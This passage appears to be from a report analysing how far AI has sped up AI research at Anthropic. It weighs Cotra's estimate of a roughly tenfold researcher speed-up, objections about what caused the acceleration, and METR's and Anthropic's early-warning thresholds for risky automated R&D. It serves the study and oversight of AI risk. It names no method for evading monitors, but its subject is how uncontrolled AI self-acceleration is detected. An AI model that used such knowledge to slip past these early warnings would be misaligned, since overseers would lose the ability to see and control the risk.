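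Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments does not speed up, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much work from researchers. Cotra allowed for uncertainty and put the figure at 4 to 9, then raised it to perhaps 10 because improvements become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times.

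On this estimate, AI may already have sped up Anthropic's researchers by about as much as the threshold METR used a year earlier. But the estimate is very sensitive to the acceleration it starts from. If methods contribute half of the progress, and before the adjustment for harder improvements, the same two steps turn a 1.4-fold acceleration into a 3.2-fold speed-up for researchers, a 1.1-fold acceleration into a 1.4-fold speed-up, and a 2.9-fold acceleration into a 23-fold speed-up. They also assume that AI caused all of the acceleration. Cotra's post is therefore a good argument for not equating a doubling of progress with a doubling of researchers' speed, but it doesn't establish that the speed-up has reached tenfold.

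The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's pace of progress doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025, so its acceleration could be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR accepts that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how well they answer this objection.

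The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's 2025 assessment cited a METR study from early that year, in which experienced open-source developers gained little or nothing from AI even on short tasks. The later result does not contradict that assessment, which made predictions for only six months, but it shows how quickly evidence that agents are not yet useful can go out of date.

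Anthropic's threshold also differs from METR's tenfold one. According to Cotra, the company's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

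Direct measurement detects acceleration only after it has begun, whereas a horizon can be projected forward, though imperfectly. Direct measurement also needs access that only the developer can grant. And it is no help with an attack that needs to succeed only once, because the harm can be measured directly only after it has happened.
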